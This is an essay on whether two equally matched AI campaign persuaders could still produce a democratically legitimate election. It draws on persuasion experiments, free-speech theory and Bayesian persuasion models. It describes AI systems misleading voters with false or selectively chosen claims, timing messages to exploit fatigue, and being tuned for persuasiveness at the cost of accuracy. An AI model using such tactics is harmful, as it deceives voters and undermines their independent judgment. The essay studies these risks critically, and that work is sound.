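# Balanced Competition Between Superhuman AI Persuaders and Democratic Legitimacy

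## What would balanced competition between superhuman persuaders have to preserve?

In balanced competition between AI persuaders, opposing political sides each use an AI system to win people over, and neither side has an advantage. This raises the question of whether the election result would be democratically legitimate, meaning that the losers, too, have reason to accept it. Writers on free speech and defenders of adversarial trials have long argued that rivalry between advocates protects the audience, because each advocate has a motive to correct what the other distorts. Their argument is one answer to the worry about AI persuasion.

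Suppose Adams and Baker are running for governor in a state with a million voters. Each campaign has an AI system that can text privately with every voter for as long as the voter wants. It tailors its arguments to the voter's age, district and earlier answers. A nurse with a mortgage reads about hospital staffing and interest rates, while her neighbour, who keeps bees, reads about pesticides. Both systems are more persuasive than any human the campaigns could hire. Adams wins by 8,000 votes in an election that would have been a tie without the systems.

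Parts of this case already exist. NPR's *Getting campaign text messages ahead of midterms?* (2026) reports that before the November 2026 midterm elections in the United States, firms were training chatbots to sound like candidates and hold personalised text conversations with thousands of voters at once. Marty Santalucia, a partner at one such firm, Vector Political, told NPR that it had sent two and a half million texts that year and held 20,000 to 30,000 conversations, or roughly one for every hundred texts. Even Ace Parsi, a Democrat running for Congress in West Virginia who called himself "personally pretty against AI", had a campaign that was texting voters with chatbots, according to CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (October 2026). Most people ignore campaign texts, so these chatbots have far less reach than the persuaders in the invented election.

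### Persuasion, manipulation and superhuman skill

*Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (Jones and Bergen, 2024), a review of research on language models, defines persuasion as influence that appeals to a person's thinking or decision-making and that the person could in principle resist. This definition excludes coercion but includes both rational persuasion, which gives people reasons and evidence they can assess, and manipulation, which misleads people, bypasses their judgment or exploits weaknesses in it.

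Suppose Adams's system tells the nurse that Baker voted against a hospital budget, and gives her the bill number so she can look it up. That is rational persuasion. If the vote never happened, the system has misled her. Even if the claim is true, the system is manipulating her if it waits until the end of a night shift to tell her because its records show that she reacts most strongly when exhausted.

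Much ordinary campaigning falls between these. The system might report the vote truthfully but leave out that Baker backed a larger budget a week later. Jones and Bergen concede that there may be no clear line between rational and manipulative persuasion, and they give the selective use of facts as an example. This is a problem because selecting facts is most of what an advocate does.

Jones and Bergen also treat manipulation as covert, which is too narrow for politics. Noggle (2021), in *Manipulation in Politics*, points out that nagging, peer pressure and guilt trips are obvious to their targets but still manipulate them. His political example is the 1964 "Daisy" advertisement, which showed a small child counting flowers just before a nuclear explosion and insinuated that Barry Goldwater would start a war. The advertisement appealed to fear openly. Philosophers have not agreed on a definition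 of manipulation, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised 2026) sorts most proposed definitions into three groups, which treat it as bypassing reason, as trickery or as pressure.

A superhuman persuader is an AI system that changes people's attitudes or choices more than the best human persuaders can with the same kind of audience, topic and medium, even if the AI writes faster. In experiments on British policy questions, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, found that AI systems moved opinion further than elite competitive debaters and professional canvassers did. When the researchers limited the AI to messages of human length at human speed, it only tied with debaters who had trained against it. The AI's advantage may come only from speed, but it would still matter in an election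 because no campaign would slow its system down out of fairness to human rivals.

An AI persuader can be superhuman in a modest sense, by beating expert humans, or in an extreme sense, by bringing most people to any view in a single conversation. Today's evidence concerns the modest sense. Of the people who began a conversation opposed to the AI's assigned position, 48% ended it in support, against 24–34% for the various groups of human persuaders. That is a large effect, though more than half of the opponents did not switch to supporting the position, and the debaters had picked issues on which they expected to do well. Most of the effect had disappeared when Hackenburg and colleagues contacted the participants again five to ten months later. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) reports sizeable effects on political behaviour as well as on stated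 attitudes. Even modestly superhuman persuasion is recent. In *How will advanced AI systems impact democracy?*, Summerfield, Argyle and colleagues judged in 2024 that language models could cheaply produce persuasive content at a roughly human level, and warned that new models might soon change this.

The extreme sense comes from forecasts and company policies. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) graded persuasive capability on four levels. The lowest level was comparable to a low-quality article, the second to a typical newspaper opinion piece or a conversation with an ordinary person, and the third to a "country-wide change agent". The highest level was a model able to "convince almost anyone" to act on a belief against their natural interest, which OpenAI called a "superhuman persuasive threat". The company stopped specifically evaluating its models for persuasion in April 2025,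 when recent ones had already reached the second level, according to Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025). OpenAI's later *Frontier Governance Framework* lists "harmful manipulation", including election interference, among the risks it covers, but describes its approach to that risk as exploratory and favours monitoring after release over testing beforehand.

*Risks from AI persuasion* (Barnes, 2021) sets a more testable bar for a highly competent persuader. A person is told that they are about to talk to an AI that may lie and can fake video, and they talk to it for as long as they like. The AI meets the bar if, about half the time, the person then trusts it above other sources of information for the next few days. Barnes saw reasons to doubt that anyone could build this soon. Humans evolved among others who wanted to manipulate them, so easy tricks should be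 scarce, and deliberate research into extreme persuasion, such as the American MKUltra programme, had achieved little. But Barnes also noted that the effect need not be permanent, as long as people come back before it wears off. The fading that Hackenburg and colleagues measured is therefore less reassuring than it seems, since a campaign can write to the same voter again just before the election.

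The problem depends on which sense of "superhuman" is meant. If Adams's and Baker's systems could each bring most voters to any view in one conversation, the count would mostly record which system had spoken last, and it would be hard to find anyone's judgment in it. The case for balanced competition is much stronger if the systems are superhuman only in the modest sense, where voters can still resist either side and compare what the two have told them.

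### Three kinds of balance

People who say that both sides have AI may mean that the two sides have equally strong models, that they have the resources and reach to deliver equally many conversations, or that their persuasion has equal effects on voters. The invented election shows how one kind of balance can hold without the others. Its illustrative figures treat each side's gains as separate, although some voters will hear from both.

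| Campaign | Conversations (Adams / Baker) | Votes gained per 100 conversations (Adams / Baker) | Total votes gained (Adams / Baker) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same model, unequal reach | 400,000 / 200,000 | 4 / 4 | 16,000 / 8,000 | Adams by 8,000 |
| Same model, same reach, unequal effects | 400,000 / 400,000 | 4 / 2 | 16,000 / 8,000 | Adams by 8,000 |
| Baker's model weaker, Baker's reach greater | 400,000 / 800,000 | 4 / 2 | 16,000 / 16,000 | Tie |

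In the first campaign, Adams has more money. In the second, both sides buy the same product in the same quantity, but Adams gains twice as much from it. Adams may have the better case, or one that suits the voters who answer texts. Persuasiveness also varies with the topic. In experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, AI's lead over human persuaders ranged from 3.0 to 9.6 percentage points across ten policy issues. The supplier may also have favored Adams. The same researchers warn that companies that build and control the models could decide which positions a model will argue for, which would give the supplier power even when both campaigns have identical access. The third campaign ends level because Baker has a weaker model but holds twice as many conversations.

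Access to AI tools does not by itself create balance. Firms were selling AI texting to American campaigns in 2026, yet experts told NPR that Republicans were adapting to AI faster than Democrats. Eric Wilson, a Republican strategist, suggested that Democrats worried more about AI's environmental footprint and its impact on labour. If he is right, a party can fall behind because of its own scruples, even if no one denies it access.

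Equal effects are not always desirable, even though they look like the fullest kind of balance. If Baker's plan for the hospitals would plainly fail and Adams's would work, honest argument would ideally move more voters towards Adams. If both sides always gained equally, the merits of their plans would make no difference.

### Three tests of legitimacy

Three standards separate the things that AI persuasion might damage. One, the truth test, is that competition should make voters' beliefs more accurate, or at least no less accurate. A common instrumental argument for democracy, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on the subject, is that it tends to produce relatively good laws, partly because it responds to people's judgments about their own interests. Voters who are wrong about what a candidate will do cannot protect those interests by voting.

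The independence test requires each vote to come from the voter's own judgment and not from manipulation. Noggle borrows the political theorist Robert Goodin's term "putative will" for the choice a person would have made without the manipulation. Rational persuasion may change that choice too, but it brings the choice closer to the facts and to the person's own deeper aims, while manipulation pulls it away from them. A government that wins votes through manipulation cannot easily point to those votes as consent. Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, distinguish the harm of the process from the harm of the outcome, and on their account a manipulated person suffers the first even if the choice turns out well for them.

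The equality test requires that the result not depend on which side has more money, reach or access to models. Equal votes are meant to give citizens an equal say, but they do this less well the more the outcome depends on who can afford more conversations. Christiano, in *Algorithms, Manipulation, and Democracy*, raises a related inequality among citizens, between those with the means to use algorithmic communication and the sophistication to resist it, and those who are vulnerable to it.

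A campaign can pass one test and fail another. Baker's system might frighten the voters of a river town into a belief about flood risk that happens to be correct. Their beliefs would be more accurate, but the voters would not have reached them by their own judgment. If two systems argue with perfect honesty, the result may still depend on which candidate can pay for more conversations. Two equally funded systems that lie with equal skill would pass the equality test but fail the other two.

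### The defence of balanced competition, step by step

One source of the defence is the marketplace of ideas, the view that open competition among opinions favours true ones, or is at least the fairest way to settle disagreement. The other is the adversarial process, in which opposing advocates each make the best case for their side before a neutral judge or jury. The argument applies to Adams and Baker as follows.

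1. Voters hear both sides. Each voter receives the strongest case for Adams and the strongest case for Baker.
2. Each side exposes the other's errors. Baker's system has every incentive to find the false claim or the missing fact in what Adams's system has said, and, being superhuman, it is good at finding them.
3. The remaining biases offset each other. Whatever exaggeration or emotional pressure survives the second step pushes in both directions with about the same force.
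4. So the voter's choice stands as the voter's own. Or, if that is too much to claim, the result of the election stands, because the distortions on the two sides have cancelled out in the count.

Jones and Bergen raise parts of this argument as possibilities. They suggest that AI-written content for the two sides of an issue may cancel out, and that sound arguments may beat specious ones once strong persuaders are defending every position. But they also suggest that people might change their opinions more often and for worse reasons, or grow so suspicious that no argument persuades them.

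The two conclusions in the fourth step need different support. The choice is the voter's own only if the biases offset within each voter's mind. The result stands as long as they offset across the electorate, so that for every person Adams's system tricks into switching, Baker's system tricks another. Offsetting across the electorate could leave the count where it would have been without the tricks, even though thousands of people cast votes that fail the independence test.

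The second and third steps are also slightly in tension. If exposing errors works, the side with the better case should gain more, so equal effects on voters may mean that exposure did little. The two steps are compatible only if the misleading parts of the campaigns offset each other while the informative parts still influence voters. It is doubtful that persuasion divides so neatly, because much of it consists of carefully selected true facts.

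Private conversations also make it harder for each side to answer the other. In a courtroom or a televised debate, each advocate hears the other and can respond in front of the same audience. Adams's system makes its claims to the nurse alone, on her phone, in words it may use with no one else. Baker's system can correct those claims only if she mentions them or it guesses what they were.

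## Does the more accurate side win when both sides have strong AI?

According to the marketplace of ideas, the candidate with the more accurate case should win if Adams and Baker have equally skilled systems that reach the same voters, because neither skill nor reach can then put one of them ahead. The argument behind this hopeful prediction is nearly four centuries old, but experiments with AI persuaders can test part of the prediction.

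### The argument and its premises

John Milton made an early version of the claim that truth wins open contests in *Areopagitica* (1644), a pamphlet against a law requiring printers to get a licence before publishing anything. He asked, "Who ever knew Truth put to the worse, in a free and open encounter?" If truth wins every open contest, censorship can only hinder it. But Milton would have excluded Catholics from the contest.

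In *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill was less confident that truth would win. He argued that a silenced opinion may be true, or partly true, and that even a false one does some good, because people who never have to answer it forget the reasons for what they believe. But he called the idea that truth always triumphs over persecution one of the "pleasant falsehoods" that people repeat to each other. He thought the real advantage of a true opinion was that someone would rediscover it sooner or later, but this could take centuries, far longer than the few months a campaign for governor lasts.

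The comparison of debate to a market entered American law in 1919, through Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes's dissent in *Abrams v. United States*. The Supreme Court upheld the convictions of immigrants who had distributed leaflets against sending American troops to Russia. Holmes wrote that the best test of a thought's truth is whether it can win acceptance "in the competition of the market" (reproduced by the National Constitution Center). Eight years later, in *Whitney v. California*, Justice Louis Brandeis wrote that the remedy for false speech is "more speech, not enforced silence", if there is time for discussion to expose the falsehood.

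Taken literally, Holmes's test could never show that the market had failed, because any idea people accepted would pass. The truth test therefore needs a standard outside the competition, such as whether Baker voted against the hospital budget. With such a standard, the argument has four premises.

1. Truth has an advantage. Other things being equal, an accurate case persuades more people than an inaccurate one.
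2. The audience hears both sides.
3. The audience can tell better arguments from worse ones.
4. Entry is open, so that anyone with a better argument can join in.

A simple formula shows what balance adds to these premises. Suppose that a campaign's gains depend partly on its skill and reach and partly on the accuracy of its case. Then:

Adams's lead = (Adams's skill and reach − Baker's skill and reach) + k × (Adams's accuracy − Baker's accuracy)

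The number k measures how much accuracy helps persuade people. Equal models and equal reach reduce the first bracket to zero, so the more accurate side wins if k is positive. If k is zero, the campaigns tie whatever the facts are, and luck or a small remaining difference in resources decides the election. The value of k could also be negative, if inventing attractive claims is easier than finding true ones that are attractive. Balance therefore removes other influences but does not by itself favor the truth.

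### The critics, and weapons that work for anyone

The legal scholar Stanley Ingber attacked the argument in *The Marketplace of Ideas: A Legitimizing Myth* (1984). He argued that people do not weigh ideas from a neutral position, because their upbringing and place in society shape what seems plausible to them. Wealthy and established groups also have much better access to the mass media. The market therefore tends to favour views that were already dominant, and then makes them look as if they had won a fair contest. Giving Adams and Baker equal reach would address the complaint about access, at least between the two of them, but the audience's upbringing and social position would still shape whose arguments seemed plausible.

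The philosopher Alvin Goldman and the economist James Cox criticized the market comparison in *Speech, Truth, and the Free Market for Ideas* (1996). Economic theory implies that competitive markets, under certain conditions, efficiently supply what consumers want, which may be neither good for them nor true. If readers prefer flattering stories, the market will supply them. The comparison is even weaker for campaigns than for newspapers, because the campaign, not the nurse, pays for Adams's system, and the campaign wants votes.

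In the 2017 Slate Star Codex essay *Guided By The Beauty Of Our Weapons*, the blogger and psychiatrist Scott Alexander called methods of winning people over "symmetric weapons" if they serve either side equally well. Violence, rhetoric and emotional documentaries are examples. A health agency can make a moving film about a smoker who died of lung cancer, and a tobacco company can make an equally moving one about a man whose cancer came from asbestos. Logical debate is an "asymmetric weapon" because, under good conditions, it helps whoever is right more. With symmetric weapons alone, Alexander wrote, "the best you can hope for is to win by coincidence". In the formula, k is zero for a symmetric weapon.

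Alexander set strict conditions for real debate. Two people with opposing views choose to talk to each other, each accepts that the other might be right, and they stick to one subject, with no audience to score points in front of. Adams's and Baker's systems meet almost none of these conditions. They never speak to each other, and neither campaign wants its system to change its position. The voter might qualify as a debate partner, but the system talking to her would not. Even good debate may not always favor the truth. *Asymmetric Weapons Gone Bad* (2019), the Astral Codex Ten Podcast's reading of Alexander's sequel, considers the possibility that the asymmetry favors the wrong side. A policy whose benefits fit in one sentence could beat a better one whose benefits take an hour to explain.

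Whether a conversation with a persuasive AI is more like the documentary or the debate depends on what moves people in such conversations, so the answer requires evidence as well as philosophy.

### How AI beat the human experts

The most thorough comparison of human and AI persuaders comes from four British experiments that Hackenburg and colleagues ran between October 2025 and May 2026. The experiments covered 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. The researchers preregistered all four, publicly recording their plans before collecting the data.

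In the first three, each participant rated a policy stance from 0 to 100. Software then paired the participant at random with a human persuader, an AI persuader or a chatbot that discussed something unrelated to politics. After a text conversation, typically six exchanges over 14 minutes, the participant rated the stance again. Only the shift beyond what the unrelated chat produced counted as persuasion. Participants did not know whether their partner was human.

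The researchers tried to make the human persuaders as strong as possible. They ran a tournament with 1,154 entrants to find talented amateurs. They also recruited debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, including four world champions. They paid these debaters to do research and let them vote on the issues. The best persuaders could win £1,000.

| Human persuaders | Number | Preparation | Shift in opinion (points) | AI's lead (points) |
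|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary participants | 132 | None | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers from the tournament | 87 | Four days' notice, three hours of practice | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | Three weeks' notice, eight hours of paid research | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | Eight further hours with the AI that had beaten them | 9.7 | 4.1 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | One week's notice | 6.9 | 5.9 |

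The AI systems shifted opinion by an average of 13.9 points on the agreement scale in the first two experiments. This figure measures how far opinions moved, not how many people switched sides. The AI systems' lead over the coached debaters comes from a comparison within the second experiment, while their other leads come from an analysis that pools three experiments. The most persuasive human, a coached debater, shifted opinion by an estimated 9.9 points, which is below the AI average.

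The coaching tool let the debaters talk to the AI, read its instructions and see what it would have written at any point in their own past conversations. They then wrote longer messages with more factual claims, but their gain of one point was too small to distinguish from chance. The AI's lead of 4.1 points fell to zero only when it had to write at roughly the debaters' pace and length. It normally wrote 294 words in under a second, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. Participants rated the slower AI's arguments as weaker and felt they had learned less from it. Their sense of being understood also fell, but only by about half as much.

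A fourth experiment measured donations instead of opinions. Participants received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children after talking either to an AI or to one of 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised funds for that charity for years. The AI increased the average gift by about 21 pence compared with an unrelated chat, and the canvassers increased it by about 7 pence. The AI's skill therefore extends to behaviour, at least when little money is at stake.

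By the follow-up survey five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinion had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had dropped from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was no longer detectable. Whether the remaining shift came mainly from accurate conversations matters a great deal for the marketplace argument. If false impressions faded faster than true ones, time would give truth the advantage Mill hoped for, and sooner than he expected. But the figures compare AI with human persuaders, so they don't show whether this happened.

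### Accurate and inaccurate claims

Results from the slowed-down AI suggest that the AI's advantage comes from the number of claims it makes. Hackenburg and colleagues used an automated system to extract the checkable claims from the persuaders' messages and check them by searching the web. The AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation at full speed and about 12 when slowed down. Judging by the increase that coaching produced, the debaters went from about three claims per conversation to between four and five.

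Across thirteen groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect (R² = 0.89). The number of *accurate* claims accounted for 75%. If claims persuaded people because they were accurate, leaving out the false ones should have improved the prediction.

That comparison is weaker than it looks because it covers only thirteen groups and, since most claims are accurate, the two counts tend to rise and fall together. Claims also can't explain everything, since the slowed-down AI made more than twice as many as the coached debaters and did no better. But other results support the same conclusion. Accurate and inaccurate claims had about equally strong links to persuasive effect, and both were equally associated with participants feeling they had learned a lot. The share of a persuader's claims that were false had almost no relation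 to whether participants thought their partner had "lied or made things up" (a correlation of 0.05, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one).

This result counts against the premise that audiences can tell better arguments from worse. Participants had 15 minutes with a partner that could produce several paragraphs in a second, and nobody else in the conversation knew the subject. Few people could check 37 claims about housing or taxation under those conditions, so the result doesn't mean the participants were stupid or careless.

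Hackenburg and colleagues offer three explanations for why the number of claims matters, but their data cannot separate them. Each claim may add a little to the case. A longer list may be more likely to include the one argument that a particular person finds convincing. Or people may take the length of the list as a sign that the case is strong. Under the first two explanations, the nurse responds to the content of what Adams's system tells her, even if some of it is wrong, but under the third she responds to the amount, and any campaign with a fast enough system could give her the same impression.

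None of this shows that lying works better than telling the truth. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) tested that more directly in an earlier and larger set of experiments. 19 language models discussed 707 political issues with 76,977 people in Britain, and the researchers checked 466,769 of the models' claims. In one condition, a model told to use made-up information made slightly more false claims but persuaded people no better. Across all conditions, false claims didn't make the models more persuasive once the researchers controlled for the total number of claims.

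In the formula, k looks close to zero, which means a false claim seems to persuade about as well as a true one. That would make AI conversation a symmetric weapon, at least when the voter talks to only one system.

However, these experiments fall short of the truth test because they recorded how far people agreed with a policy, and agreement is not accurate or inaccurate in the way that a belief about a hospital budget is. A person could learn more true facts and still support the worse policy. The researchers also checked claims one at a time, so a persuader that left out everything inconvenient could have scored perfectly. Adams's system could tell the nurse the truth about Baker's vote, omit the larger budget Baker supported a week later, and pass every fact-check.

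### What happens when campaigns optimise for persuasion

Suppose both campaigns try to make their systems as persuasive as possible. In the 2025 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues tested several ways of doing this, and those that made models more persuasive tended to make them less accurate. Overall, 81% of the claims were accurate. But when the researchers told the March 2025 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o to rely on facts and evidence, it became more persuasive and, surprisingly, less accurate: 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. The model made many more claims when given this instruction, apparently more than it could fill with accurate information.

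Another method used a reward model, a second AI system trained on 56,283 earlier conversations to predict which replies would change people's minds. For every turn of a new conversation, the persuader drafted at least a dozen replies and the reward model picked the most promising. With open models, whose weights anyone can download, this increased persuasion by 2.3 points and reduced accuracy by 2.2 percentage points. Accuracy fell, although nobody had asked for falsehoods, because the procedure selected replies for persuasiveness without checking whether they were true.

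Hackenburg and colleagues also estimated that a persuader combining the most effective options would shift opinion by 15.9 points and make 22.1 claims per conversation, 29.7% of them inaccurate. The average persuader in the study made 5.6 claims, 16% of them inaccurate. On these figures, a voter who talked to the optimised system would hear about three times as many true claims and seven times as many false ones as one who talked to the average persuader. Whether she ended up better informed would depend on which claims she remembered.

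This pressure remains when both sides have equally strong AI. If Adams's campaign and Baker's both tune their systems for persuasion, their gains may cancel out in the vote count, but the nurse hears more false claims from both. If accuracy loses votes, a campaign that stops alone will be at a disadvantage. Fortunately, the trade-off is not inevitable. In the same study, training open models on examples of successful conversations made them more accurate, with no detectable loss of persuasive power. By 2026, some of the newer AI persuaders were more accurate on average than the human ones, while others were much less accurate.

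Later work also complicates the idea that presenting more facts is the way to win. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) reports two American experiments with 19,145 participants, comparing seven models with human campaign messages on immigration and the minimum wage. On immigration, the models raised support for the policy by about 20 percentage points on average, compared with 13.5 for a short video of a human advocate. On the minimum wage, the figures were 13.6 and 5.9, although the figure for the human advertisement comes from an earlier experiment, reweighted to match the new participants. A conversation also takes longer than a video lasting under a minute, so the comparison is more useful for estimating what campaigns could gain by switching from videos to AI conversations than for judging which is more persuasive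 per minute.

Telling the models to use information did not make them more persuasive overall. It helped Anthropic's Claude and xAI's Grok, but it nearly halved the effect of OpenAI's GPT-5, from 20.4 to 11.0 percentage points. When Chen and colleagues analysed the conversations, they found no link between persuasion and the use of named sources and numbers, but a strong link between persuasion and urging people to do something, such as sign a petition. Admitting uncertainty or trade-offs was associated with less persuasion. These are correlations, and a model may hedge more when it talks to a sceptic. But if hedging does reduce persuasion, a campaign would have a reason to remove the qualifications an honest adviser would include, and k could drop below zero.

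The same experiments show how hard it is for both sides to have equally strong models. In the second experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.5 shifted opinion by 18.7 percentage points and Grok 4 by 11.8, so two campaigns that had each bought a leading model in late 2025 could have differed that much in persuasiveness. Every model was also more persuasive when it argued for the two policies than against them, but it faced different people in each case, so the difference might come from the audience or the issues rather than the model.

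### Does evidence do any work?

Experiments on conspiracy theories give a better impression of human judgment than the results so far, which may suggest that people will believe anything if there is enough of it. In *Just the Facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) asked Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed, then had an AI argue against it. They removed one component of these conversations at a time to find out what made them effective.

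With every component included, belief fell by 10.9 points on a 100-point scale. Telling people beforehand that the AI would try to change their minds made no clear difference, and neither did presenting the exchange as a debate. But belief fell by only 3.8 points when the researchers told the AI to persuade without facts or reasoned argument, so in this setting the evidence accounted for most of the effect. An AI that wrote half as much and made a third fewer claims was at least as effective.

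However, Costello and colleagues had the AI argue against theories that the evidence mostly contradicts. Their results show that facts help the accurate side, but to show that truth has an advantage, the same AI would have to do worse when it argued for those theories. There is reason to doubt that it would, because research cited in the introduction to Hackenburg and colleagues' 2026 experiments found that AI could persuade people to adopt conspiracy beliefs as well as to reject them. People can respond sensibly to evidence and still be bad at detecting when it is made up, like the nurse who changes her mind because of a bill number when the bill may not exist.

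### Three replies on behalf of the marketplace

Defenders of AI persuasion can point out that voters already get attack advertisements and slogans, many of them selective or misleading. Hackenburg and colleagues argue that AI should be compared with whatever it replaces. A 14-minute conversation that answers questions could easily leave someone better informed than a 30-second advertisement. Stafford's December 2025 newsletter essay, *Language models are persuasive*, goes further and calls the 2025 findings good news. Language models persuaded by citing evidence and making arguments, as people do, and psychological tricks added little. Tailoring the message to the individual, which many people had feared most, added less than half a point in the 2025 experiments. Stafford also expects people to stop trusting models that lie to them, and notes that anyone persuaded by one side will probably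 hear from the other too.

The comparison with existing advertising is fair, and it could well come out in AI's favour. The point about trust is harder to accept, because people can only withdraw trust from a source once they notice that it is unreliable, and the participants in the 2026 experiments did not notice. Trust could still collapse if journalists or the rival campaign exposed the false claims, but that would depend on those outsiders knowing what Adams's system had told the nurse in private.

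Another reply is that the truth's advantage could come from the persuaders. Mill thought people should hear arguments from those who actually believe them and defend them in earnest. If AI systems also argue better for positions they hold, and those positions tend to be correct, the accurate side would have an edge even with an undiscerning audience. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) tested the first condition in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*. They put 300 moral dilemmas and contested questions to four language models, kept the 145 on which every model gave stable answers, and treated those answers as the models' beliefs. The models then debated each other, with a weaker model as judge. All four won more often when they argued for what they "believed".

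The debaters may have won with their own beliefs simply because the judge shared them. Models trained on similar text may well hold similar opinions. When different debaters argued over the same question at the same time, the judge picked the same answer about 84% of the time on average, regardless of who defended it. Carro and colleagues take this as a sign that the judge relied heavily on its prior views. A second AI model, which compared individual arguments without knowing where they came from, found the arguments against the debaters' beliefs clearer and more relevant. When the debaters could choose a side, they tended to choose the one that would please the judge described to them.

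Since the questions had no agreed answers, these debates could not show whether the more accurate side won. The result still raises a problem for elections. If both campaigns use the same model, and it argues better for positions that match its own opinions, then those opinions give one candidate an advantage. This would help the more accurate side only where the model happened to be right. Otherwise it would be a bias built into the model, and whoever trained the model would be responsible for it.

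The last reply defends competition without claiming that truth wins. Cafe Hayek (2018) quotes a longer passage from Holmes's dissent, in which he sounds less confident than in the famous line about the market. He calls the theory of the Constitution "an experiment, as all life is an experiment", and says that people must constantly bet on predictions that rest on imperfect knowledge. On this reading, nobody is reliable enough to decide in advance which opinions are true, so it is fairest to let them compete. Adams's and Baker's supporters each had their chance, so the losing voters cannot complain that a censor settled the matter against them.

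This defence holds even if k is zero, and it is hard to see what experiment could refute it. But a defender of AI campaigns needs to show more than equal treatment. A coin toss would also treat Adams and Baker equally, and nobody would say that its winner had a mandate. A competition of arguments is better than a coin toss because it gives people reasons and lets them judge. If their judgments depend on the number of claims, whether or not the claims are true, the procedure is still fair to the candidates but less clearly fair to the voters.

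### Who fills the market with arguments

The premise of open entry also faces a problem. The philosopher Robin McKenna's *Sophistry on Steroids?* describes a "marketplace of arguments", the arguments available to a society when it discusses an issue. No one can think of every relevant argument alone, so people depend on others to supply them. Ideally the marketplace is representative, meaning that it includes the main arguments on every side and that minor or weak ones do not crowd out the rest.

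McKenna worries that a few powerful actors could dominate this stock. Humans need a lot of time to come up with arguments and get people to read them, but an AI system can produce huge numbers of arguments in minutes, for any conclusion its operator chooses, and only a handful of companies can build the leading models. Even if the systems offer real arguments and their owners mean well, he argues, a few firms would largely determine which arguments people come across. This worry does not depend on AI being more persuasive than humans, and McKenna doubted it would ever be much more persuasive. The 2026 experiments contradict that doubt and strengthen his argument, since the same few systems are now also more persuasive in individual conversations.

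Entering the persuasion business may be cheaper than McKenna assumes. In the 2025 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues raised a small open model's effect from about 6 points to about 9 with their method of picking the most persuasive of a dozen replies. That put it level with a much larger commercial model from August 2024. A local charity or a minor candidate might manage something similar, though the experiments don't show that they could afford millions of conversations.

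Balance between two campaigns also doesn't address part of his worry, because the arguments voters hear can still be lopsided. Adams and Baker might agree that the state should keep its small rural hospitals and disagree only about how to fund them. Their systems would then give a million voters excellent arguments about funding, and each side would fully answer the other. But nobody would tell the nurse that a few larger hospitals might save more lives, unless a third group could afford to reach her.

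### One persuader at a time

In all the experiments described here that measured changes in human opinion, each participant heard from only one persuader on a given issue. This is their most important limitation for understanding balanced competition. Some people in the 2026 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues came back for several conversations, but within each experiment every conversation was about a different issue. The experiments by Lin and colleagues on support for candidates likewise gave each voter a single chatbot. The studies' design meant that no participant heard both sides, so none was in the nurse's position.

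A defender of the marketplace can therefore argue that participants missed the false claims because the studies left out the opposing system that is supposed to protect people by pointing them out. If Baker's system had told the nurse that the bill number did not exist, she could have looked it up. The estimate of k might be close to zero with one persuader and well above zero with two opposing ones.

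It might also stay where it is. Baker's system can challenge true claims as easily as false ones, and the nurse would need to tell honest corrections from dishonest ones, which is the same kind of judgment that participants were bad at. If each system makes 37 claims, she hears 74 in half an hour. Correcting a claim properly often takes longer than making it, so a system that uses its messages for corrections has less room for its own case. Speaking last may also help. In the AI-judged debates of Carro and colleagues, where one model answered after the other, the judge systematically favoured the second speaker.

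Research on AI debate puts two systems in front of human judges, but under rules closer to a courtroom's than a campaign's. A more direct test for elections would have people talk separately to two AI persuaders about the same question, with the facts clearly on one side. It would then measure what people believed about those facts and whom they supported. Half of the AI pairs would be able to see and reply to each other's messages, and the other half would not.

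## When does rivalry between persuaders bring out the facts, in theory?

Since the 1980s, economists have built mathematical models of audiences that hear from several persuaders. The models leave out most of what happens in a real conversation, but they give precise conditions under which rivalry brings out the facts. We can check an election like the one between Adams and Baker against those conditions.

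### One persuader who cannot lie

Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011) asked in *Bayesian Persuasion* whether a persuader can gain anything from a perfectly rational listener who knows his aim. The listener is Bayesian, meaning she updates her beliefs by the rules of probability and allows for how the persuader selected the evidence.

Suppose the nurse thinks there is a 0.4 probability that Adams is the better candidate, and will vote for him if that probability reaches 0.5. If she learns nothing more, she votes for Baker. Adams's system can choose what someone investigates, but it cannot make anything up and has to publish the result. Say it commissions an outside audit of the two hospital plans and decides how strict the audit will be.

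A perfectly strict audit would pass Adams only if he really is better, so he would win with probability 0.4. A lenient audit can double that probability. It always passes Adams if he is better, and it still passes him two times out of three if Baker is better. Out of 100 cases, Adams is better in 40 and passes in all of them. Baker is better in the other 60, and Adams passes in 40 of those. He therefore passes in 80 cases and is the better candidate in half of them. Even though the nurse knows that the audit was lenient and why, a pass raises her belief that Adams is better to 0.5. That is just enough for her to vote for him, so he wins with probability 0.8.

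No other investigation would do better. A rational person's possible beliefs after an audit must average to her belief before it, because otherwise she could predict which way her belief would move and adjust it now. If she ends up at 0.5 or higher with probability p, that average is at least 0.5 × p. It must equal her initial belief of 0.4, so p cannot be more than 0.8.

In Kamenica and Gentzkow's example, a prosecutor faces a judge who knows that 30% of defendants are guilty. By choosing the right investigation, the prosecutor gets the judge to convict 60% of defendants.

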